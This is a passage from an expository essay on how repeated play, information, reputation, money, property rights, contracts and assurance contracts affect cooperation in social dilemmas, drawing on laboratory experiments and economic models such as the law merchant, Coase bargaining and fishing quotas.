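Experimenters reproduce the weight players put on the future by ending a game at random. If each round has a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, δ is 0.75 for players who care only about their total earnings. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers that used this method or one-off games, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants.

Early experiments found only a modest effect. In one from 1978, people played a single repeated game against a computer for each value of δ. In later experiments, people played many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, so they could learn. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round. The figures for the later experiments are Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for the payoffs used in 1978, which are T = 15, R = 10, P = 0 and S = -5 on the scale of the herder game.

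| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 experiment | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Later experiments, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Later experiments, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium for these payoffs when δ is at least 1/3. People learned to defect when δ was far below that level and to cooperate when it was far above. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience in games where it was not an equilibrium.

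By the seventh game, 49 per cent of people started by cooperating where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it was not. About half still began by defecting even where cooperation was an equilibrium, which counts against Taylor's expectation that players will settle on the equilibrium they all prefer.

One reason seems to be the fear of being the only one to cooperate. The condition for the grim strategy leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating alone, but people cooperate less when S is worse. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to play grim or always defect. Playing grim is then the better choice only if

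δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the herder game, this raises the threshold from 1/11 to 1/6. If a lone cooperator lost 5 units instead of 1, the stricter threshold would be 3/8, while the original would still be 1/11. Even meeting the stricter condition does not ensure cooperation. When the payoffs met it, 56 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game, compared with 16 per cent when the payoffs did not.

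With δ at 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated when the payoffs on the herder scale were T = 13.3 and S = -3.3, but only about a third did in two other games with the same δ where a lone cooperator lost more. Talking gives people a way to reduce the fear of cooperating alone, which may be why a single chat raised cooperation so much in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games.

Early luck also affects whether people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their last game had run for 15 rounds instead of 5. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore develop different habits.

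Most participants behaved as if they were following always defect, grim or tit for tat, so they seem to have used the threats that the theory relies on. Their main motive appears to have been self-interest, and although goodwill may help, they did not need much of it to cooperate. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, generosity in other games did not predict who would cooperate. When players could make a separate choice for the last round, they cooperated less in it.

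In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length, to check that people were responding to an uncertain future and not just to a longer game. Experienced players cooperated more when the end was uncertain. But when Lugovskyy and colleagues made the same comparison in public goods games, an uncertain end did not raise contributions overall. The evidence that repeated dealing encourages cooperation is therefore stronger for trade between two people than for public goods such as a town's levee.

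Taylor doubted that experiments could tell us much about either, arguing that they are too short for impatience to matter and that the payoffs are too small to make people choose carefully. Ending games at random only partly answers the first objection, because it replaces impatience with the risk that the game will stop. The second objection still stands. In the games Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, each player also saw exactly what the other had done, which helps cooperation and is an advantage that many real groups lack.

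## What must people know about one another for cooperation to pay?

Outside the laboratory, a herder may not know who overgrazed the meadow, and a merchant may not know whether a stranger cheated his last customer. Three kinds of information could matter: the payoffs, the other player's current move, and that player's past behavior. In a single round, a player needs only his own payoffs to see that defection is best. Past behavior matters when someone can respond to it in later rounds.

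### Payoffs and present moves

Suppose a herder could count the other herder's animals before choosing how many of his own to graze. Overgrazing leaves him one unit better off whatever the count, so knowing it doesn't change his choice. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who sees his partner set off after the stag will go too.

Learning the other player's payoffs can make cooperation less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which defection is dominant for only one player. Suppose the second herder dislikes taking advantage of a considerate neighbour, so that overgrazing alone is worth 9 to him instead of 11. If he knows nothing about the first herder's payoffs and thinks the first is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back, he will hold back too. If he learns that the first herder has the usual payoffs, he can work out that the first will overgraze,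 so he does better to overgraze as well.

### How often must a cheat be caught?

When the herders meet again, each can punish only what he finds out about. Suppose a herder stops cooperating for good once he has proof that the other overgrazed, and that each offence leaves proof with probability m. He never retaliates without proof, so there are no false alarms. A herder who overgrazes once gains T − R. With probability m, he then loses R − P in every later season, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) to him now. Cooperation therefore holds when

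**T − R ≤ mδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).**

If m is 1, this is the earlier condition for perfect detection. With δ at 0.5, the future loss in the herder game is worth 10, so m must be at least 0.1. If a lone defector earned 15, m would have to be at least 0.5. Patience can make up for poor detection, because with δ at 0.9 the future loss is worth 90, and an m of about 0.06 is enough even if a lone defector earns 15.

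Detection here means knowing who defected. Ostrom's players could tell from their group's total only that somebody had.

### False alarms

A herder might also blame his neighbour for damage that a drought caused. Let f be the probability that cooperation ends after a season in which both held back, and let m now be the probability that it ends after one of them overgrazed. The condition becomes

**T − R ≤ (m − f)δ(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).**

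False alarms weaken the incentive to cooperate in two ways. An honest herder may be punished anyway, so cheating raises the chance of punishment by only m − f. Future cooperation is also worth less because a false alarm may end it. When δ is 0.5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 raises the minimum m needed for cooperation from 0.1 to 0.21 in the herder game, and from 0.5 to 0.65 if T is 15.

Much of the harm from false alarms falls on honest people. With δ at 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 100 to each herder, but a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm every season reduces this to about 53 if retaliation is permanent. If the herders forgave each other after one season of retaliation, cooperation would be worth about 92. One season of retaliation would still deter a herder who could earn 15 by cheating, provided that every real offence led to it.

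*Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that dealings, including those in online markets, often fail even when both sides act in good faith. Most models of how communities punish cheats either leave out such accidents or allow for only a few.

### Strangers who know each other's record

Someone other than the victim can punish a cheat. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model a community of merchants who keep changing partners and play a Prisoner's Dilemma at each trade. A merchant trades honestly unless his partner broke the rules in his previous trade, in which case the merchant cheats him. A merchant who broke the rules has to trade honestly next time, even though his partner will cheat him, and this restores his good standing.

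Merchants have a reason to punish cheaters by cheating them, because cheating is profitable and because others will punish anyone who doesn't punish them. With the herder payoffs, this arrangement needs the same δ as tit for tat between two neighbours, but δ now refers to a merchant's next trade with anybody. Cooperation can hold even if two merchants never meet again, as long as each trades often enough with the community as a whole.

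For this to work, a merchant has to know more than whether his partner cheated last time, because some of those who cheated were only punishing a cheat. Milgrom and colleagues prove that if merchants know nothing about their partners' past behaviour, and a merchant's cheating cannot affect his future partners, everybody cheats, however patient they are.

### A judge with a list

Milgrom and colleagues then ask how merchants could get enough information cheaply. They take their inspiration from the "law merchant", commercial rules that private judges applied in medieval Europe, and from the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. The judge in their model cannot seize goods or jail anyone. He hears disputes and keeps a list of merchants who have not paid the damages they owe. Each trade has six steps:

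1. Each merchant may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid damages.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who asked in the first step may spend C to complain that his partner cheated.
4. The judge, who never makes mistakes, orders a cheat to pay damages of J to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

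Merchants trade honestly only if both have consulted the judge and neither has unpaid damages. Suppose they have the herder payoffs with T = 15, a discount factor δ of 0.5, a fee Q of 2 for consulting the judge, and a cost C of 3 for making a complaint. An honest trade earns 8 after the fee, and the right to keep trading is also worth 8. If the judge ordered a cheater to pay more than 8, the cheater would give up trading instead, and a victim who foresaw this would not complain. Damages must also be at least 5 to remove the gain from cheating and at least 3 to make complaining worthwhile, so any amount from 5 to 8 works. If a complaint cost 9, no amount would work.

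Each merchant helps the others by acting in his own interest. He consults the judge because only merchants who do so can complain if they are cheated, and partners cheat anyone who cannot complain. If someone cheats him, he reports it to collect damages. The cheat pays the damages so that he can keep trading. Nobody trades honestly with a merchant who has refused to pay, because he will cheat them whatever they do.

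Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, nobody spends anything on complaints, and the only running cost is the fee for consulting the judge. In one example, the merchants trade honestly if δ is at least 0.9, even though cheating earns seven times as much as an honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to invent a debt unless a merchant bribes him. A merchant who expects one bribe to lead to endless demands does better to refuse and miss a round of trade. The judge then loses his fee, so he has no reason to make the threat. With the payoffs and fees above, this result requires a δ of at least 0.62, compared with about 0.38 if the judge is honest. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop merchants from bribing the judge to hide real debts.

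### Did the fairs work this way?

The model shows that a judge without the power to use force could keep strangers honest, but not that the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves describe fairs that went well beyond keeping a list, controlling who could enter and jailing merchants caught cheating.

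An article on Econlib cites other examples of trade without state enforcement, including Orthodox Jewish diamond dealers who did without contracts and hawala, an informal system for sending money abroad that has worked for centuries without state oversight. It also describes David Skarbek's comparison of prisons around the world. In small prisons, inmates can keep order by shunning people who break the rules. This doesn't work among large numbers of strangers, so inmates of large prisons turn to gangs that make rules and threaten harsher punishments. Where officials govern well, as in Norway, inmates have little need to organise themselves. The comparison suggests that a large group without an effective state may end up with its own, possibly harsh, enforcer.

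### Communities without records

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, shows that a community can sometimes cooperate even when nobody keeps records and each person knows only his own experience. In the strategy Pei (2023) sets out in *Lecture 16*, everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who has defected or met a defector defects against everybody from then on. One defection spreads through the community and eventually comes back to the person who started it, so if people are patient enough, nobody wants to defect first.

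The threat works slowly in a large community. Each defector can turn only one other person into a defector per round, so the number of defectors at most doubles. In a town of 10,000, defection would take at least 14 rounds to reach everyone, and after ten rounds about nine people in ten would still be cooperating. With δ at 0.5, a loss ten rounds away counts for only a thousandth as much as a loss today.

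Victims of a defection may not want to defect against others, either. Someone who has met one defector knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, and can slow the collapse by cooperating too. He will defect only if he would lose enough by cooperating with another defector. Pei notes that the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single mistake also destroys cooperation for everyone.

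In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison showed how amnesties could fix much of this. Everyone sees the same random number after each round, and when certain numbers come up, they all start cooperating again. Patient players can then cooperate whatever the payoffs, and occasional mistakes do limited damage. But if some people always defect, others may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.

Ordinary shopping poses a further problem, because a buyer who receives bad goods often has no way to cheat in return. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one and gets 0 by not buying. After one bad purchase, she still expects nearly every other seller to be honest, so she keeps buying and punishment never starts to spread. Pei describes a more elaborate strategy that delays punishment until many people have reason to join in, but it works only in a large community of very patient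 people.

Kandori's other main result is that people can cooperate much more easily if each carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes with their conduct. The law merchant's list is one such label.

### Anonymous groups in the laboratory

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested what information people need by putting 160 participants into groups of four. Group members were randomly paired each round to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5, and the chance of another round (δ) was 95 per cent. In theory, cooperation required a δ of at least 0.44 if people knew only their own experience and 0.25 if they knew everybody's moves, so full cooperation was possible in every version.

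| What players knew or could do | Rate of cooperation | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Knew only what happened in their own pairs | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Also saw everyone's moves, without names | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Knew only their own pairs, but could pay to fine a partner | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| Saw everyone's past moves, with identities | 81.5% | 81.5% |

People who knew only their own experience cooperated more than half the time. Those who had met a defector became less cooperative, as Kandori's strategy requires, but about 40 per cent of moves did not fit that strategy. Group size also made a large difference, and people in anonymous groups of 14 cooperated only 23.6 per cent of the time.

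Knowing that someone in the group had defected did not help cooperation when people could not tell who it was. Players seem reluctant to punish indiscriminately. When they could give up 5 points to take 10 from a partner, cooperators who met a defector did so 58 per cent of the time. Those who punished the defector cooperated in the next round 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for those who did not. Being able to punish one partner apparently made them less inclined to defect against the next.

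When identities were known, players tended to punish partners who had cheated them personally and to ignore how a partner had treated others. Any two players in a group of four meet about once every three rounds, so much of the benefit of known identities may have come from repeated dealings with people they recognised rather than from a public record.

*Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports a later experiment that tested records more directly. The cooperation rate was 48.2 per cent without records, 37.5 per cent when people could pay to see an anonymous partner's past actions, and 49.4 per cent when they could pay to make a partner's action known to future partners. Neither option significantly improved cooperation. In theory, the law merchant's list should work better because it comes with damages, which give victims a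 reason to report cheats.

### Money in place of a record

Money can replace knowledge of a buyer's past. A seller who accepts a coin does not need to know whether the buyer has ever helped anyone, because the seller can spend the coin later. Many monetary theorists think money exists only to make up for missing information of this kind.

In *Money and trust among strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) tested this with tokens that had no value of their own. In each round, half the players could give up 6 points to help a partner gain 12. Players changed roles at random and learned what share of the group had helped. In some groups, a player who needed help could offer a token for it. The table gives the cooperation rates that Bigoni and colleagues reported.

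| Group size | Without tokens | With tokens, when the player in need had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Tokens helped most in the groups of 32 and did harm in pairs, where the players could rely on each other directly. The figures overstate the benefit somewhat, because they leave out meetings in which the player in need had no token. But tokens also helped in another experiment that counted all meetings, in which members of groups of eight took turns to help. By the last game, the cooperation rate was 71.9 per cent with tokens and 47.1 per cent without.

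Tokens punish only the person who refuses to help, since that person earns no token and cannot buy help in the next round. Two people can also trade this way whatever the rest of the group does. *Partners or Strangers?* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2019) reports another experiment, in which people could choose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers where they could earn more. Without money, they were reluctant to join the larger groups, and those who did achieved much less of the possible gain.

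The supply of tokens also matters. When each of the eight players started with five tokens, the cooperation rate in the last game was only 14.6 per cent, because players who already had plenty had little reason to earn more. Something must therefore limit the supply of money. The experimenters did this here, and governments usually do it elsewhere.

The computer also exchanged the token and the help at the same moment, so nobody could take a token and then refuse to help. A customer who pays in advance for goods sent by post has no such protection. When people use money, the seller does not need to know the buyer's past, but the buyer still needs to know whether the seller can be trusted.

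### Online ratings and fake reviews

Online marketplaces use seller ratings to give buyers this information. A rating resembles the law merchant's list, but a cheated buyer usually receives no damages. A buyer who writes a warning spends time helping future customers and may get nothing in return. Honest reviews are therefore a public good, and buyers have a reason to leave the writing to others.

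Fake praise makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose a seller faces the herder payoffs with T = 15 and δ = 0.5, so m must be at least 0.5 to deter cheating. If future buyers learn of 60 per cent of frauds through reviews, the seller does better to stay honest. If fake praise then hides one warning in four, m falls to 0.45 and he does better to cheat. Fake complaints from rivals act as false alarms. If they gave an honest seller a one-in-ten chance of losing his customers each round, m would have to be at least 0.65.

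Sellers may face their own Prisoner's Dilemma over fake reviews. Each gains customers by buying them, whatever the others do, but if all sellers buy them, they have all paid for ratings that buyers no longer believe. A marketplace that wants buyers to return has a reason to stop them, much as the law merchant protects his future fees. It may be less strict if it earns a commission on the sales that fake reviews bring in.

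Ratings also depend on sellers keeping the same identity. A seller who can open a new account after each fraud has little reason to worry about the old one's ratings. A deposit or a trial period for newcomers reduces this problem, as it would for herders who move from meadow to meadow.

### Disclosure and fraud law

Private records can therefore support a good deal of honest trade, but they may not do so more cheaply or reliably than law. Milgrom and colleagues argue that state enforcement mainly made trade cheaper to police, rather than making enforcement possible for the first time. If a court can seize a cheat's property, merchants do not have to check every partner. In the example above, this would save 1,000 merchants 2 units each per round, or 2,000 altogether. The saving is a real gain only if the court costs no more to run than the private judge and is no more corrupt.

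Fraud law can also deter people who have little reputation to lose. With δ at 0.5, a cheat who loses all future cooperation loses only 10. If victims identify one cheat in ten, the average loss is 1, which is too little to deter cheating that gains 5. A court that fined the same one in ten 60 units would impose an average loss of 6, as long as the cheats could pay. Such heavy fines would be dangerous if the court often convicted innocent people. A law against fake reviews could also help by making private ratings more accurate.

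Ratings and fraud law do little good when nobody notices the fraud. Buyers can warn others or go to court when a parcel does not arrive, but they may never find out that a medicine is weaker than its label claims, and may sincerely recommend it. A law requiring manufacturers to publish test results gives buyers information that honest reviews cannot, but someone still has to check the tests. A private certifier could do this if it cared enough about its reputation, though it would face the same temptation to take bribes as the law merchant. The case for compulsory testing is stronger when mistakes could kill people before the certifier's reputation suffered than when buyers can judge a purchase within a week.

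## Can property rights, contracts and prices remove the dilemma?

Ratings and fraud law discourage people from cheating in trades they have already agreed to make. Dwight Lee's *Prisoners’ Dilemmas and Cooperation* (2002), another column for the Foundation for Economic Education, makes the broader claim that markets "excel at promoting cooperation by eliminating prisoners' dilemmas".

Lee asks what would happen without markets under the Marxist rule "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need". Whatever others do, a person does best by claiming many needs and little ability. Even people who want to do their share will stop once they see shirkers living off them. A state can force people to work, but Lee thinks it cannot find out what work each person does best or make them do it with enthusiasm. In a market, people learn from prices what others want and are paid for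 supplying it.

The swap of caps shows how property rights can help. Bill and Rose faced a dilemma because each could keep their own cap and take the other's. Suppose a court returns any cap whose owner got nothing in exchange. Bill can no longer end up with both caps, worth $25 to him. He has $15 worth if they swap and $10 worth otherwise, so offering his cap can't hurt him and gains him $5 if Rose offers hers.

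The market case is strongest where ownership is clear, courts are reliable and owners can withhold goods from people who don't pay. Lee accepts that markets do not remove every dilemma. He blames pollution on the lack of a market in the right to dump waste, which suggests creating one. It is harder to say how far people can extend ownership to clean air, shared pasture or flood protection.

### Cattle, crops and a bargain

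In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that a business and the neighbours it harms might solve the problem themselves by bargaining. Most economists had thought that the business should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move away. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer adds $3 of damage.

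Suppose the third steer would earn the rancher $2 a year before any payment for damage. If the law makes him pay for the $3 of crops it destroys, he loses $1 on the steer, so he doesn't keep it. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 for him to give up the steer, and the rancher will accept anything above $2. At $2.50, both are 50 cents better off. The rancher keeps two steers under either rule.

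| | Third steer earns $2 | Third steer earns $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rancher must pay for damage** | Gives it up, to avoid losing $1 | Keeps it and pays the farmer $3 |
| **Rancher need not pay** | Gives it up for a payment between $2 and $3 | Keeps it, because the farmer won't offer more than $3 |

The law determines who pays whom, but the size of the herd depends only on whether each additional steer earns more than the value of the crops it destroys.

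Sometimes it is cheaper for the victim to change what they do. Coase imagines a field that earns the farmer $2 after costs but loses $3 worth of crops to the cattle. A rancher who has to pay for the damage would rather give the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty. If they could not make such a deal, the farmer would keep planting the field and the cattle would keep damaging the crops.

The herders could also gain if they all agreed not to overgraze. But Coase's argument relies on binding agreements, which a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma rules out. He shows how people can escape the dilemma if someone will enforce their contracts.

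### When bargaining fails

People cannot trade a right until they know who holds it. Coase describes an 1879 English case in which a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen. The confectioner had used one of his machines for more than 60 years, but its noise kept the doctor from listening to patients' chests. The court gave the doctor the right to stop the machinery. The confectioner could then have offered to buy that right, but before the ruling each could reasonably expect the other to pay.

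Bargaining also costs money. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Getting rid of the steer that earns $2 and does $3 of damage makes the rancher and farmer only $1 better off between them. If a contract costs $2, they won't make one, and the steer stays or goes depending on whether the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic", and most of his practical conclusions concern cases where it isn't.

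Even two neighbours may fail to agree if each hides what a deal is worth. The rancher might claim that the steer earns $2.90, while the farmer claims to lose only $2.10 worth of crops. If neither gives way, they miss a bargain that would have helped both. The rancher might also threaten to keep more cattle than he wants, so that the farmer will pay him to remove the extra ones. Coase thought such tactics would not affect the final size of the herd, but this assumes that the two eventually agree.

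When many parties have to bargain, the bargaining can become a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose a factory's smoke does $5 of harm to each of 100 neighbours, and a $300 filter would prevent it. The filter is worth buying because the total harm is $500. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbours have to raise the $300, and each would like the others to pay.

Giving the neighbours a right to clean air fixes this case, since the factory would buy the filter. Suppose instead that the filter costs $800. The factory could then save money by continuing to pollute and paying each of the 100 neighbours at least $5, but it would need permission from all of them. Once 99 have accepted $5, the last can demand up to $305. If several neighbours hold out for that much, the factory has to buy the filter, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

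Coase thought governments should sometimes regulate rather than leave people to bargain. He thought regulation was particularly likely to help when smoke affected many people, but that economists tended to overestimate its benefits. Sometimes the cheapest course is to put up with the harm. Anomaly similarly distinguishes a neighbourhood playground, which the people who want it can usually arrange by contract, from the ozone layer, which benefits too many people for them even to find one another.

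### Dividing the pasture

If one person owned both the ranch and the farm, no bargain would be needed, because the owner would lose the crops as well as earn the profit from the cattle. Coase gives this as one reason firms exist, and supporters of privatisation apply similar reasoning to shared resources.

The economist Harold Demsetz gave a well-known version of the argument for property rights in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). Hardin's herders added too many animals because each bore only a share of the damage. If each herder has a separate plot, he bears all the damage an extra animal does and has no reason to add one once the plot is full. An owner who saves grass this year can also use it next year, or sell the land for more.

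Demsetz thought people would create property rights when the gains became large enough to justify the effort and expense. He argued that this happened in Labrador, where the fur trade made beavers more valuable and indigenous hunters divided the forest into family territories. Beavers stay close to home, so a family that spared some could expect to find them later. On the American plains, where grazing animals roamed widely, private hunting territories would have been harder to enforce and less useful.

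Ostrom doubts that private ownership is the only solution, as some of its supporters claimed, or that it is always a good one. Herders who divide a meadow have to build fences, maintain them and watch for trespassers. In her herder game, dividing the meadow could raise each herder's profit from 0 to 10. If fencing and guarding cost each herder more than 10 a season, they would be worse off than if they had kept overgrazing.

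Dividing the meadow also leaves each herder more exposed to patchy rainfall. Suppose rain falls on only one half each season, and grazing earns 20 units on the wet half and nothing on the dry half. Two herders who share the whole meadow and keep to their limits can earn 10 each every season. If they divide it, one earns 20 and the other nothing. With rain equally likely on either side, a herder then has a one-in-eight chance of getting no grass for the next three seasons, which could be long enough to lose the herd.

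The herder with no grass could buy some from the other, or they could insure each other against drought. Ostrom points out that these arrangements also cost money to set up, and that the herders would not need them if they shared the land. But sharing works only if something other than private ownership prevents overgrazing.

Fish are harder still to divide, because they move. Ostrom quotes Colin Clark, who wrote in 1980 that individual property rights in sea fisheries were "virtually out of the question". A government can instead give people rights to use certain equipment, fish at a certain time and place, or catch a certain amount. Each fisher then owns a right to take fish, but the fish in the sea remain shared.

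### Trading fishing quotas and pollution permits

A tradable fishing quota gives its owner a share of the total catch allowed each year. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes and two fishers have 50 tonnes each. The first makes a profit of $100 a tonne, while the second has a better boat and makes $300. If the first sells all 50 tonnes of quota for $200 a tonne, each is $5,000 better off, and the total catch stays the same.

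Individual quotas can also stop fishers from racing one another, because a crew with its own share of the catch can wait. If officials instead close a fishery as soon as the total catch reaches the limit, each crew has a reason to catch fish before the others do, so they all spend money on faster boats and fish in bad weather.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) studied 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 used such quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its previous peak, although catches can also fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. By 2003, fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Quotas may not have caused the whole difference, since well-run fisheries may have been more likely to adopt them.

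Later research provides stronger evidence that quotas slow the race to fish than that they rebuild fish stocks. *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries* (Essington, 2010) found that quotas made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year but had little effect on most of the averages. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) found that American fisheries with quotas spread their catch over longer seasons.

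Trading quotas does not set a safe catch limit. If the stock can sustain 100 tonnes a year and officials allow 150, trading only makes overfishing more profitable. Quota owners do have a reason to want a safe limit, because their shares are worth more if the fish last. But each owner can still gain by cheating. An extra tonne earns the second fisher $300, while everyone shares the loss of future fish. Somebody therefore has to check the landings and keep out boats that have no quota. Governments usually do both jobs, set the limit and decide who gets the first shares.

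Pollution permits work in much the same way. Suppose a permit to emit a tonne of smoke sells for $50. A firm that can prevent a tonne for $30 gains $20 by doing so and selling its spare permit, while a firm that would have to spend $80 does better to buy a permit. The market therefore leads the firm that can reduce emissions for less to do so.

Lee presents permits as an example of markets removing a dilemma, since each firm now gains by polluting less, whatever the others do. But a permit is worth $50 only because the government limits the number of permits and penalises firms that pollute without one. The limit and the penalties change the firms' payoffs, and trading permits lets firms meet the limit more cheaply than if every firm had to make the same cut.

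### Pledges that people get back

Nobody can divide a levee's protection into separate shares, but residents can agree to fund the levee before anyone builds it. In an assurance contract, people pledge money on condition that enough others do too. If too few sign, they get their money back.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons for not contributing. People may fear that their money will be wasted, or hope that others will pay for them. Someone who would never knowingly free-ride might still refuse for the first reason. A refund removes that fear, and Tabarrok's contract goes further by paying signers a bonus if the target is missed.

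In the levee example, the project fails unless all 100 residents pay $250 each, and the levee is worth $500 to each of them. The table shows what one resident gains or loses, assuming a $5 bonus in Tabarrok's version.

| What the other 99 do | Pay with no refund | Sign a refundable pledge | Sign a pledge with a bonus | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pay or sign | $250 | $250 | $250 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | -$250 | $0 | $5 | $0 |

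With an ordinary refund, signing risks no money, but a resident who expects someone else to refuse has nothing to gain from signing. If signing takes up time worth $1, a resident will sign only if the chance that all the others will sign is above 0.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without a refund. But if everybody is sure that the plan will fail, nobody will sign and it will fail.

The bonus makes signing the dominant strategy, even after allowing for the $1 of time. If all the others sign, a resident's signature gets the levee built, and if anyone refuses, it earns the resident $5. If everyone follows this reasoning, all 100 sign and the organiser pays no bonus. The most the organiser could owe is $495, if 99 people signed and one refused.

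An organiser with no competitors could charge each resident almost $500 and keep nearly all the benefit. Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards the $250 cost.

In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok sees other advantages of pledges over a tax. A tax prevents free riding but creates "forced riders", who have to pay more for things than they are worth to them. Pledges also help show whether people want a project, while officials have to estimate its value. He cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the supply of public goods. Crowdfunding websites have raised billions of dollars with ordinary refundable pledges, but many of their projects reward backers with a product that others don't get, which makes free riding less of a problem.

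### When fewer people need to pay

The contract works less well when the levee needs only 60 payments of $250. Suppose the organiser still offers each signer $5 if the plan fails.

| Number of other residents who sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 59 | $5 | $0 |
| Exactly 59 | $250 | $0 |
| 60 or more | $250 | $500 |

Refusing is now the better choice if at least 60 others sign. The bonus prevents an equilibrium in which nobody signs, and Tabarrok shows that in some equilibria exactly 60 people sign and the other 40 ride free. But the residents still have to settle which 60 will sign. If they decide separately and all follow the same strategy, each signs in equilibrium with a probability of about 51 per cent, and the chance that at least 60 sign is only about 5 per cent.

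The organiser could avoid this by requiring all 100 residents to sign for $150 each. Signing would be dominant again, but one refusal would cancel a levee that 99 people were willing to buy. The organiser might then ask the 99 for another $1.52 each to cover the missing $150. A resident who expected this would have a reason to refuse, so the contract works only if residents believe that the organiser will cancel the levee if anyone refuses.

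Even when the organiser's promises are reliable, a contract can fail because people's valuations of the good are hidden. Tabarrok considers a large group in which each person's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, and only that person knows it. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only half the time.

Suppose the maximum is $500. By Tabarrok's formula, an organiser dealing with 100 people can expect to raise about $1,000, after bonuses, for a good worth about $25,000 to them in total. With 10,000 people, the good is worth $2.5 million, but the organiser can expect only about $10,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise finds that the money such contracts can raise grows only with the square root of the number of people. The contracts are more promising when an organiser can identify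 a group whose members all value the project highly.

Tabarrok also assumes that someone enforces the contract. Otherwise, the organiser could keep the pledges or refuse to pay the bonuses. A court could enforce it, or perhaps a private judge like those at the medieval fairs. Either would do less than a government that taxes the residents, because it would only hold people to what they had signed.

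If an organiser can exclude people who don't sign, as with a toll bridge, free riding disappears no matter how many signatures the project needs. Lee's levee column gives pay television and lighthouses as examples of public goods that sellers have learned to withhold from people who don't pay.

### Who made ships pay for lighthouses?

Economists from John Stuart Mill to Paul Samuelson used the lighthouse as an example of a job for government, on the grounds that its keeper cannot collect money from passing ships. Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, replied that none of them had studied how lighthouses were run. Trinity House, a seamen's guild with public duties, built no lighthouses between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. They got permission from the Crown to charge tolls, which agents collected at the ports according to a ship's size and the lights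 it had passed. Coase concluded that the government had only established and enforced property rights.

Critics think this understates what the government did. David Van Zandt's research, as summarised by the Cato Institute, found that lighthouse owners needed official permission, had monopoly privileges and received fees that the government set and collected. Coase himself mentions that customs officials commonly collected the fees. Candela and Geloso (2018), in *The lightship in economics*, defend private provision but report another historian's finding that the Crown could fine or imprison shipowners to make them pay.

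A shipowner could not use the port without paying for the light, so the toll was more like the levee tax than the price of a cap, though only ships presumed to have benefited had to pay it. Private investors raised the money and took the risk of building, while the state dealt with free riders by making the toll compulsory. This history is good evidence that a government need not build or own a public good, but weaker evidence that people will pay for one voluntarily.

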